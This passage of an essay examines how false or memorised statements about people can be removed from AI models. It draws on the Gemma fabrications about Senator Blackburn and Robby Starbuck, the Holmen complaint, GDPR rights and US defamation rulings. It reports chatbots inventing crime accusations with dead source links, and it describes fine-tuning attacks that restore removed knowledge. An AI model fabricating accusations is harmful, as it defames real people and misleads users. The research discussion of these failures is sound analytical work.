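Other developers also fine-tune the released model for a language or a trade, merge it with another model, or train a smaller model on its answers. Each resulting model can inherit the accusation. By April 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, according to Google's *Gemma 4*.

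Even people who install the corrected weights can undo the correction by accident. Many compress a model so that it runs on an ordinary graphics card, and both compression and further training can bring removed content back.

### The Gemma case

At a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 29 October 2025, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn confronted Google's Markham Erickson about the company's Gemma model. She said it had generated a fabricated accusation of child rape against the activist Robby Starbuck and a false claim that she had publicly defended him. According to a transcript from Blackburn's office, Erickson replied that he did not know the examples and that Google was working to reduce such errors. Blackburn told him to shut the model down.

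The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second fabrication, which concerned Blackburn herself. When prompted with "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma generated a claim that a state trooper had accused her during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate. In the fabricated account, she had pressured him to obtain prescription drugs, and their relationship had involved non-consensual acts. No such accusation exists, and the campaign took place in 1998. The output also included links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories. Blackburn asked Google whether the claim came from the training data, fine-tuning or the way the model generates answers, and what Google would do to remove it from the model.

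On 31 October Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try out models. According to VentureBeat, Google said that people who were not developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and the removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Google formally replied on 6 November in a letter described in Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, wrote that all large language models make such errors and that the errors affect people of every political view. He suggested checking this by putting a different name in the question. He added that problems arose when consumers used small open models meant for developers to customise, and when a question contained a misleading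 premise.

In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) argued that the model "has not been contained". Developers had already built its weights into hundreds of applications, and removing the model from AI Studio did not stop them. Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, so she concluded the harm came from Google's choices and was avoidable. She again told Google to shut its models down until it could control them.

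Blackburn was right about containment, but her remedy fails for the same reason, because Google can shut down its own servers but not other people's copies. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence. Gemini might have answered correctly because it is more capable, because it could search the web, or because a filter stopped the claim. A filter would not have come with Gemma's weights. One answer without an accusation is also little evidence of how often a model makes one.

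An engineer would use Bhatia's test with other names to find out whether the problem was specific to Blackburn. If Gemma produces accusations against any politician when asked a leading question, the weights may contain no stored statement about Blackburn to remove. The wrong year and the dead links also point to fabrication. But neither side published counts, so the exchange doesn't settle whether the problem was specific to her or whether Google's models are biased against conservatives, as she claims. The complaint about misleading premises is a poor excuse in any case, because a model needs to be able to answer no when someone asks whether an accusation exists.

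Google brought Gemma back to AI Studio within about five months. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 and offered the two largest versions there, and Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models*, the documentation site, links to one of them. Amazon's cloud business began offering the new models to its own customers in June, according to AWS's *Gemma 4 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Blackburn had put the number of downloads at more than 200 million. Google counted over 400 million in April, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, reported one billion in August. (These are downloads, so the number of people is smaller.)

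Google did not mention Blackburn's complaint when it announced Gemma 4, and there seems to be no public record of a correction to the older weights. In July, Wulfsohn (2026) reported in *Conservative activist Robby Starbuck notches major legal win against Google* that a Delaware court had allowed Starbuck's defamation suit, which also concerns Gemma, to proceed.

### Who can correct a derivative model

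Suppose a developer releases the weights of the model that calls Lind a fraudster. One firm fine-tunes the model on regional news, another compresses the result, and a newspaper uses the compressed version for its website's chatbot. A voter reads the accusation there. Lind will probably complain to the newspaper, because its name is the only one she can see.

Graßhoff and colleagues call the derivatives in such a chain "models in the dark". Companies in the chain typically know nothing about anyone more than one step away, and the person affected knows even less. If the newspaper corrects its copy, the other models in the chain can still produce the accusation. The newspaper's chatbot may not change even if Lind finds the original developer and persuades it to act.

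The firm that fine-tuned the model, rather than the original developer, could have introduced the accusation if its collection of regional news included the blogger's post. An engineer can check this by asking the parent model the same questions, provided the newspaper knows which model that is.

How far a correction can spread depends on how the developer distributes the model. If it only offers the model as a service, it has one copy to update. If it supplies the weights to selected customers, it knows who they are and can send them a new version. The French data protection regulator would also have it restrict them by contract to that version where necessary. Once the weights are public, Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to reach everyone who has them. (The section on data protection covers the legal duty to notify recipients.)

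Even if the small firm receives the update, it can't just replace its weights with the corrected ones, because it would lose its own fine-tuning. It would have to repeat that fine-tuning on the corrected model, or apply a separate correction to its own version and test it. Graßhoff and colleagues stress that a method that works on one model may not work on another, even if both were trained on the same data. For a model merged from several others, it may be unclear whose update is relevant.

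One suggestion is that the correction should sometimes be made further down the chain, for example when the company that received the complaint lacks the resources. But there is no standard procedure for deciding who should make it. The newspaper can change the model's weights, but only the developer can search the original training data for the 30 documents.

### Updates, licences and takedowns

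Graßhoff and colleagues propose that published models include an update mechanism like the ones in ordinary software. The weights are only numbers, so the program that runs them would have to check for corrections, and its user could switch that off. The size of the updates is another obstacle. At 16 bits per weight, the largest Gemma 4 model takes up about 62 gigabytes, and Graßhoff and colleagues know of no established way to make model updates smaller.

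A model edit might be an exception. A ROME correction to one matrix consists of two lists of numbers. For Llama 3 8B, these would contain about 18,400 numbers in total and take up less than 40 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the whole model. However, the correction would fit only unmodified weights, and it would have all the weaknesses of editing described earlier. It would also reveal whom it was about, since a recipient could compute the keys for likely names and see which one matched the correction. Anyone who keeps the old weights can make a similar comparison after a full update, so a public correction can draw attention to the accusation.

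Developers have also tried to require updates through their licences. Willison noticed in February 2024 that the first Gemma terms required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and that the same clause was in licences for the image generator Stable Diffusion and in licences from the BigScience project. By 1 April 2024, Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* no longer included this requirement.

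Google's current *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover models older than Gemma 4, allow Google to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. If Google ends the agreement because of a breach, the user must delete every copy and derivative. But running an old version is not in itself a breach. Google would also have to find the user, and it has no evident way to switch off a copy on an offline computer. Gemma 4 has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which grants permission irrevocably and requires no updates.

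Licences may be more useful for tracing models than for recalling them. The older Gemma terms require anyone who passes on a modified version to mark the changed files and include a notice that names Gemma. If the small firm and its successor had both complied, the newspaper could tell Lind where its model came from.

Most people get their models from a few sites, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and Ollama, so these sites have considerable influence over which version spreads. They can remove a model, but then all its users lose access to it there because of one false statement, and somebody can upload it again under another name. In Lind's case, it would make more sense for the developer to replace the old files with corrected ones. New users would then get the correction without having to know about it. The sites could also attach a warning to models derived from the old version, but only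 if the uploaders declared it as the parent.

### The LAION-5B dataset

Recalling a training dataset does little about models already trained on it, as the history of LAION-5B shows. The German non-profit LAION published this list of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions, in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that it had confirmed more than 1,000 of the linked images as child sexual abuse material.

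LAION withdrew LAION-5B at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 suspect links found with the help of child protection organisations. Anyone with an old copy could compare it with the new list and delete the links that were no longer there. LAION had also removed many harmless links, so the comparison didn't reveal which ones were illegal.

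None of this changed the models that developers had already trained. The Stanford group recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself from Hugging Face in August 2024, saying that it had planned to retire research models it no longer maintained. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and copies remained available.

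It is hard to tell what the illegal images contributed to those models, because they made up a tiny fraction of the dataset and a model can combine what it has learned from legal pornography with what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children. Bogen and colleagues describe this kind of latent information. Even a model trained on the cleaned list might therefore produce illegal images.

### Filtering before training

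Developers can't recall weights once they are released, but they can try to keep unwanted material out from the start by filtering the training data, so that every copy and derivative begins without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered the training data for some of them.

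The filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 texts on the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier then examined the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. In a stricter version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged in the first stage, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

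The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On questions about the unwanted subject, they scored no better than chance when they rated each possible answer separately, and somewhat better when they could compare the options, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest option gave the right answer 46 per cent of the time in the original test.

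They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, over up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, whereas other researchers had consistently undone existing safeguards within a few hundred steps. The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran a gentler test, fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and its result matters most for derivative models. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted subjects, much as RMU does, but had no effect on what the filtered models could answer. A firm that fine-tunes a model on regional news might therefore unintentionally bring back an accusation that circuit breaking had suppressed.

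The filtered models could still use the answer when a passage in the prompt contained it. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage together. O'Brien and colleagues also added deliberately false documents on the subject to the last part of training, hoping to make the knowledge harder to restore. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores instead. They suspect that the models had picked up enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

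Their models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and they deliberately removed too much rather than too little. The limited memory models described earlier are more precise, since they exclude single facts from training instead of whole documents. The 2026 results of Xiao and colleagues showed that methods for finished models have improved, so the advantage of filtering may be smaller than it looked in 2025. However, the attacks were different, so the results are not directly comparable.

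### Filtering for one person

Someone like Lind finds out about the accusation when the chatbot makes it. By then the model has been trained and may be on thousands of computers, so filtering the training data can only help with the next model.

This would take little extra work, because the first stage is a simple text search. A developer could add the name of everyone with a justified complaint and search for those names near words for crime. The classifier would then pick out the documents that actually accuse Lind. Leaving out 30 documents about her would have almost no effect on the model, compared with the 8.4 per cent in the biology experiment. The developer would need to keep the list secret, because it would amount to a register of people and the accusations against them.

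The classifier would be much less certain to work, because texts on dangerous biology share a technical vocabulary, while an accusation against Lind looks like any other report of a fraud case. The experiment also tested whether fine-tuning could restore a whole field of knowledge. A single accusation is far easier to restore, since anyone can fine-tune the next model on the blogger's post.

Filtering would not have helped Blackburn, because no news story contained the accusation against her, so there was no document to leave out. Like retraining, it would not help Lind if the model had confused her with her predecessor. If the model instead read the accusation against Lind on a web page, it would still summarise it after filtering, just as the biology models used the passage in the prompt.

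A developer could also filter training data before anyone complains, by removing whole categories of text such as home addresses or anonymous accusations of crime. No other form of filtering could protect people from the first model that would otherwise harm them. It suits addresses well, because few users have a legitimate need to get a private person's address from a chatbot. Removing anonymous accusations would lose more useful information, because some are true and a classifier can't tell which.

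### What open weights make possible

Open release also lets people find and fix such statements in ways that a closed model does not allow. Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of a book a model had memorised because the weights let them compute the probability of every token. Lind might need to ask a closed chatbot hundreds of questions to detect a rare accusation, but a technically skilled friend with the weights could directly compute the probability of "Marta Lind is a convicted fraudster". He would still have to think of the other wordings, but he would not need the company's permission or have to rely on its account of its own tests.

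The newspaper in the example can also repair its own copy by editing the weights or adding a filter on the day Lind complains, while a customer of a closed model would have to wait for the developer to change the weights. Researchers developed ROME, NPO and RMU on models whose weights they could change, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effect of removing the documents. Because Google released Gemma's weights, outsiders can investigate where the claim about Blackburn came from, although nobody appears to have published such an investigation.

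Released weights can also protect users' privacy. The smallest Gemma 4 models run on a phone without an internet connection, so someone can ask about an illness or a divorce without sending the question to any company. For the same reason, no company can see when a copy of an old model still generates the claim that Lind is a fraudster.

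## The rights to erasure and correction in data protection law

If Marta Lind lives in the European Union, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights over her personal data, so she doesn't have to rely on the company's own removal policy. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. National regulators enforce the GDPR and can order changes and impose fines.

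### The main provisions

Five articles matter most in a case like hers:

- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody has complained.
- Article 11 concerns controllers that can't tell whose data they hold. They need not collect extra information just to find out. If they can show that they are unable to identify someone, her rights to correction and erasure lapse unless she supplies information that identifies her.
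- Article 16 is the right to rectification, which means having inaccurate data corrected. People can also have incomplete data completed, for example with a statement of their own.
- Article 17 is the right to erasure, which applies only on certain grounds. One is that the controller processed the data unlawfully. Another is that the person has objected and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. The right gives way where freedom of expression and information requires the processing.
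- Article 19 obliges the controller to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The controller has one month to respond to a request and can take two more if the request is complex. Training a leading model can take most of a year.

These rules work well enough for ordinary records. In the web-page version of Lind's case, the accusation may be in an index or a stored copy of the page, where the company can find and delete it. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, treats a knowledge base connected to a model as a place where people can exercise their rights directly. It also warns that someone may blame the model for an answer that came from such a source and send her request to the wrong company.

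Article 19 is hard to apply once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer doesn't know who has them. CNIL suggests that developers announce new versions publicly and encourage people to delete the old ones.

### Whether a model contains personal data

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection regulator published a discussion paper arguing that large language models store no personal data. Training produces numbers that describe how tokens, often fragments of words, relate to one another. In the regulator's view, none of those numbers is information about a particular person, even if the model can later assemble a name from the fragments. The regulator also argued that an answer matching the training data doesn't prove that the model stored that data, and that deliberately extracting such data may take disproportionate effort. On this view, Lind could exercise her rights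 over the chatbot's answers and the text that people type into it, but could not demand any change to the weights.

Five months later, the national regulators took a different position together, through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Whether a particular model contains personal data therefore has to be decided case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

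1. that someone could extract her data directly from the model
2. that someone could obtain her data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident

The assessment has to consider all the means the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model available to the public therefore needs stricter testing than one only a company's employees can use. Passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks the test included.

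The Hamburg argument is weak where a model has memorised a lot. A text file also consists of numbers, and Cooper and colleagues extracted an almost complete Harry Potter novel from one model's weights. The argument is more plausible for an obscure person whom the training data mention a few times, since the model may have retained nothing about her. But the EDPB's test applies to the model as a whole, so the GDPR covers the model if even one person's data can be extracted from it. CNIL expects the GDPR to usually apply to large language models trained on public sources, because they can provide information about people, especially public figures. Lind would still have to show that the model contains something about her.

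Regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the EDPB's opinion, but it doesn't bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice appears not to have ruled on the question yet.

Two copyright judgments from November 2025 offer a comparison, since both courts had to decide whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The Munich regional court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a case against OpenAI about nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models contained copies of them, even if these existed only as probabilities. The High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of the agency's photographs. The judge held that the model did not store the photographs and never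 had.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics, while the London judge found that the model in her case stored no copies. OpenAI could appeal against the Munich judgment, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The Munich court and the EDPB both infer what a model contains from what people can get out of it. It should be easier to show that a model contains personal data than that it contains a copyrighted work, because copyright protects particular wording, while "Lind was convicted of fraud" is information about her however it is worded.

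### Whether a fabricated statement is personal data

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office, asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies had been found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. In the story, he had also tried to kill his third son and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one.

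The Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with the Norwegian regulator in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had violated the accuracy requirement in Article 5. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune its model to give accurate results about him, to restrict the processing of his data in the meantime, and to consider a fine.

It is hard to argue that a story about someone isn't personal data just because it has no source. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would be pointless if false information didn't count as personal data. The EDPB likewise refers to personal data obtained from a model as "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)". CNIL was more explicit in an earlier version of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), where it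 said that a model's output about an identifiable person can be personal data regardless of its accuracy.

That version also said that the GDPR may not apply when a model trained on anonymous data writes clearly labelled fiction and a character happens to share a real person's name. It added that if the personal data in an answer are inferred from what the user typed, the user is responsible for them, not the provider. A company might try to use this second point when a user asks a leading question, such as whether Lind has been convicted of fraud, but the defence would be weak if the model added a court and a date that the user had not supplied.

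Even the Hamburg regulator accepts that people have rights over outputs, but it is harder to say what those rights require when a statement exists only once the model has generated it. OpenAI can delete Holmen's chat, but the weights may contain no stored murder story to delete, and a new chat could produce the same story or a different one. For fabrications, the accuracy requirement in Article 5 may therefore be more useful than erasure, because it can be read as a duty to make false answers less likely.

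ChatGPT displays a warning that it can make mistakes. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by noyb, argues that a company can't escape the accuracy requirement with a disclaimer. A task force of European regulators had similarly found in May 2024 that warnings about ChatGPT's output are helpful but not sufficient.

The complaint goes too far, however, when it treats OpenAI's statement that outputs may be inaccurate as an admission that its model cannot comply with the law. Article 5 requires OpenAI to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, but it doesn't require perfect accuracy. Whether OpenAI took those steps depends on the facts about its training, filters and handling of complaints. Its handling of complaints doesn't look good, since noyb says that Holmen received only a standard reply when he contacted the company.

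In a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that it had since improved by adding web search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but objects that the false information may still be in the model. The change in ChatGPT's answers doesn't show whether the information is still there.

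### Finding someone in the model

Before correcting or erasing anything, the company has to work out what the model holds about the person, and its search may find little. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from a Dutch resident who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI replied that its training data have no index of people. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this wouldn't find every mention of someone. A search for the complainant's verified address found nothing. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs.

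The complainant had told OpenAI in October 2024 that they were still dissatisfied. They didn't reply when the regulator later asked whether they accepted the outcome, and the regulator treated their silence as agreement. It closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request. The promised filter was also limited, since one that looks for a person's email address will miss a blog post that gives only their name.

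Article 11 could excuse a company from going further. CNIL accepts that developers generally can't identify everything a model has memorised about someone, and that they may be able to rely on this article. They must then, where possible, let the person help identify it. She could send the prompts that produce the statement. CNIL also recommends that developers have a procedure for testing the model with carefully chosen questions. If testing neither confirms nor rules out memorisation, the company should tell her so.

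Graßhoff and colleagues warn that Article 11 could become a loophole if regulators interpret it broadly. They also think it is debatable whether a company has to audit its model for one person's benefit, because the audit may expose other people's data.

The loophole seems unlikely to help the company much against Lind. If she sends it a question containing her name and a chat in which the model calls her a fraudster, the company can hardly claim that it can't tell who the answer is about. It could still be unsure whether a rarer or vaguer answer describes her or another Marta Lind.

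### Whether a company must retrain

CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to erase or correct data in a model, but doesn't require it in every case. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the burden on the company, including the computation, staff and money required. Harms that can count in the person's favour include false claims that they committed a crime or are dead.

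In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase him from a large language model that gives users correct information about his official role. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and its developer must in principle offer a solution.

Lind's case is somewhere in between. She holds public office, and retraining a chatbot's model would cost as much in her case as in the public figure's. But the accusation is false, and she is not asking for everything about her to be removed from the model. A regulator following CNIL would probably expect the company to address the accusation, though not to retrain the model immediately.

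CNIL allows companies to collect requests and deal with them together in a periodic retraining. If the retraining can't happen within the deadline, they can use filters until it does. They can also use filters for longer if retraining remains disproportionate, but only if they show that the filters are effective and that users can't get around them. OpenAI's block on the name "David Mayer" would probably have failed that test. CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to detect and mask personal data in a model's answers over filters that use a list of people who have complained. Such rules suit a coding assistant better than a chatbot that voters use to ask about their councillors.

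Juliussen and colleagues, whom Graßhoff and colleagues quote, interpret the law more strictly. They argue that Article 17 gives people a legal basis for demanding full retraining, because it is the only method proven to guarantee removal.

The wording of the GDPR gives them some support. Article 19 has an exception for disproportionate effort, but Article 17 has no such exception for the erasure itself. CNIL responds that a request for erasure usually follows from an objection, which a company can override if it has compelling grounds. This is less convincing where the company processed the data unlawfully, because that ground for erasure doesn't involve weighing interests. Article 16 also doesn't mention cost as a reason to leave inaccurate data uncorrected.

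According to the EDPB, if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, regulators can order the developer to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or even the model. The order has to be proportionate, and regulators may consider technical and financial feasibility, the risk to people, and the seriousness of the violation.

The technical premise of the stricter view is also too narrow, because SISA provides a guarantee too, though only if developers split their training data in advance. More importantly, a right to retraining would do little for someone like Holmen, since no known document accused him of murder.

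Retraining is impossible if the developer has deleted the training data. According to CNIL, a developer that can't identify people in its training data need not keep the data just to honour later requests. Without the data, the developer can only adjust the existing weights or filter the output. CNIL stresses that this position depends on current technology, so a refusal that is lawful now may not be lawful once unlearning improves.

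### The complaints and the Italian fine

Neither of the two best-known complaints about false statements has led to a decision on any of these questions. noyb filed the first in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it in response to certain prompts. The complaint went to the Austrian regulator, which decided that it wasn't solely responsible for the matter. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator in January 2025 and was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

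Ireland is involved because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company's data processing affects people in several countries, the regulator where it has its main European establishment takes the lead. In the Holmen complaint, noyb tried to avoid this by targeting OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office mainly handled sales and had no real power over the model. The case did not stay in Norway, however. noyb's case page lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead regulator and still showed the complaint as pending 20 months after it was filed, with the last entry dated 30 June 2025.

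Italy's regulator had moved much faster, temporarily banning ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data in March 2023. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. The court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, before the Italian regulator reached a final decision. The court held that the Italian regulator should therefore have handed the case to the Irish regulator at that point.

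The Italian regulator had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court found no legal basis for the distinction. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

Even if the fine had survived, it would have had little bearing on cases like Lind's, because the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers was not among the violations. According to the judgment, the fine concerned an unreported data breach, the legal basis for training, information for users, age checks and an earlier information campaign that OpenAI had failed to carry out.

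This leaves the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, with most of the responsibility. Its report on five years of supervising AI, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them. The report has sections on subjects such as the right to object and children's data, but none on accuracy, correction or erasure. That may only reflect its scope, since a different part of the regulator handles complaints. Still, more than two years after the first complaint, companies have no Irish decision on what correcting a model means.

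### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, in November 2025. One amendment deals with special categories of personal data that are hard to remove from a model. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing these categories, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

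The amendment would create an exception for developing and operating AI. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data. If they found any in a training dataset or a model, they would have to remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would instead have to effectively protect the data, without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties.

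This would write into law something like CNIL's compromise, which lets suppression replace removal. A working filter could then be enough for a company whose model has memorised someone's diagnosis, but a filter that leaks wouldn't protect the data effectively. Developers that publish their weights would find this particularly difficult, because the filter isn't part of the download.

The clause would not cover the accusation against Lind, because the GDPR deals with data about criminal convictions and offences in a separate article and does not include them in the special categories. Her political opinions would be covered, although as a councillor she has presumably made many of them public. The clause also offers little to people whose data nobody has noticed in the model, since a company must first find the data.

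A second proposed article would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to process ordinary personal data when developing and operating AI, subject to safeguards. In the Commission's version, the safeguards include protection against disclosing data that remain in the model and an unconditional right to object. An objection could support a request for erasure, so the right might give Lind a stronger claim than she has now, although the article is meant mainly to help developers.

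In September, the proposal was still before the Council, where the member states negotiate, and its text may change considerably. noyb's *AI* (2026) reported that month that a leaked draft from the Council's Irish presidency would make the use of personal data "in the context of AI" generally lawful. noyb is campaigning against the change, which it calls "digital expropriation", so its summary may not be neutral.

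### California and South Korea

California has answered by statute whether an AI model can contain personal information, the question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagreed. Under AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, and the law's examples include AI systems capable of outputting it. A company covered by the state's privacy law therefore can't argue that its model is exempt because weights are only numbers.

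However, the rights attached to that information are narrower than in Europe. Californians can ask a business to delete information it collected from them, which would not include a blogger's post about them. They can also ask it to correct inaccurate information, but the law excludes much of what is publicly available. If Lind lived in California, she would have a better argument that the model contains her data, but it would be harder to argue that the company must remove it.

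In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad propose that American regulators match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning up to deletion of the whole model. Companies would use lighter filters for everyday safety and exact methods for legally significant requests, partly because exact methods leave a record that an auditor can check. Hutson and colleagues regard unlearning as only a partial remedy, since traces of the data may still shape what a model generates about someone.

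South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also lets companies choose a combination of safeguards that suits their system. The options in its July 2024 guidance on training AI with publicly available personal data include fine-tuning, filters on prompts and answers, and unlearning. Like CNIL, the commission accepts that removal may be incomplete, but CNIL starts from retraining and requires companies to justify anything less.

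## Defamation claims and what courts order

European regulators have not yet decided what counts as correcting a model, but courts have begun to rule on defamation, the law of false statements that damage a reputation. A defamation claim concerns what other people read, so Marta Lind would not have to prove that the model's weights contain anything about her. It would also make little difference whether the model had memorised the accusation or fabricated it.

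### What an American claimant must show

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026), a Delaware judge, writes that a claimant in that state must allege that a statement was defamatory, that the defendant passed it to a third party, that it referred to the claimant, that the third party understood its defamatory character, and that it caused injury. The third party need not have believed the statement. For some kinds of statement, traditionally including accusations of serious crime, the claimant doesn't have to prove a specific financial loss.

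The claimant also has to show that the defendant was at fault. For a private person, showing carelessness is usually enough. A public official or public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require ill will. The Supreme Court set this rule in 1964 to protect criticism of officials. If Lind sat on an American town council, the rule would probably apply to her.

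Actual malice is hard to prove against a chatbot company because nobody there reads an answer before the user does. Adams explains that the claimant must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind, not just the organisation as a whole. Those people may never have heard of Lind before she complains.

A complaint changes that, because once she has sent them the chatbot's answer and an official certificate that she has no criminal record, they can hardly claim not to know the answer is false. The certificate matters because American courts have generally not accepted a bare denial as proof that a publisher knew the truth, since guilty people also deny accusations. Courts have also treated a refusal to retract a false statement as evidence of actual malice.

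### Volokh's proposal

In his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*, the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed that when someone tells a company its model is producing a specific false statement about them, the company should check the complaint and block the statement. If the company does nothing and the model keeps producing the statement, a court could find that the company is knowingly or recklessly publishing a falsehood. Volokh compared this with copyright law, under which websites take down files after a complaint, although the AI company would have to check its model's output instead.

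The proposal works best for falsehoods that are easy to check. If a chatbot attributes a quotation to a newspaper article, an employee can look for the article. A conviction is nearly as easy to check where court records are public.

Actual malice doesn't depend on whether a block is perfect. A model rarely repeats itself word for word, so a block, like the filters described earlier, can easily be too narrow or too broad. A company that installed a reasonable filter and tested it could argue that an occasional failure was not reckless.

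The risk of abuse seems more serious to me than the problem of wording.

A politician who really was convicted of a crime can complain as easily as Lind can. If a company risks a lawsuit by keeping a statement but risks nothing by blocking it, it has a reason to block true statements too. Volokh's rule would let the company reject a bad complaint, but to do so safely the company would have to investigate it, and OpenAI says it can't do that when facts are disputed.

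How much a complaint proves about later answers is also debatable, because the model generates each one anew. If the chatbot accuses Lind in 60 of 100 conversations, the company knows after her complaint that the chatbot will soon repeat the accusation. If it accuses her once in 100,000, the company knows the claim is false but has much less reason to expect it in any given answer. The proposal also does nothing for people who never learn that the chatbot has made false claims about them.

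American internet services have a further defence in Section 230, a federal law that protects them from liability for content that other people provide. Volokh argued that the law doesn't cover statements a company's own model composes. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot quoted the blogger's page word for word.

### Walters v OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it answered that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Walters had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, first refused to dismiss his claim, without giving reasons. After the two sides exchanged evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May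 2025.

The court found that Riehl had not believed the answer and that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. Walters argued that OpenAI acted with actual malice because it promoted ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it makes things up. The court rejected this argument because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

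Walters had not asked OpenAI for a retraction before suing. The ruling therefore protects a company that knows its model makes errors in general, but does not settle whether a company is liable after it receives a complaint about a specific error.

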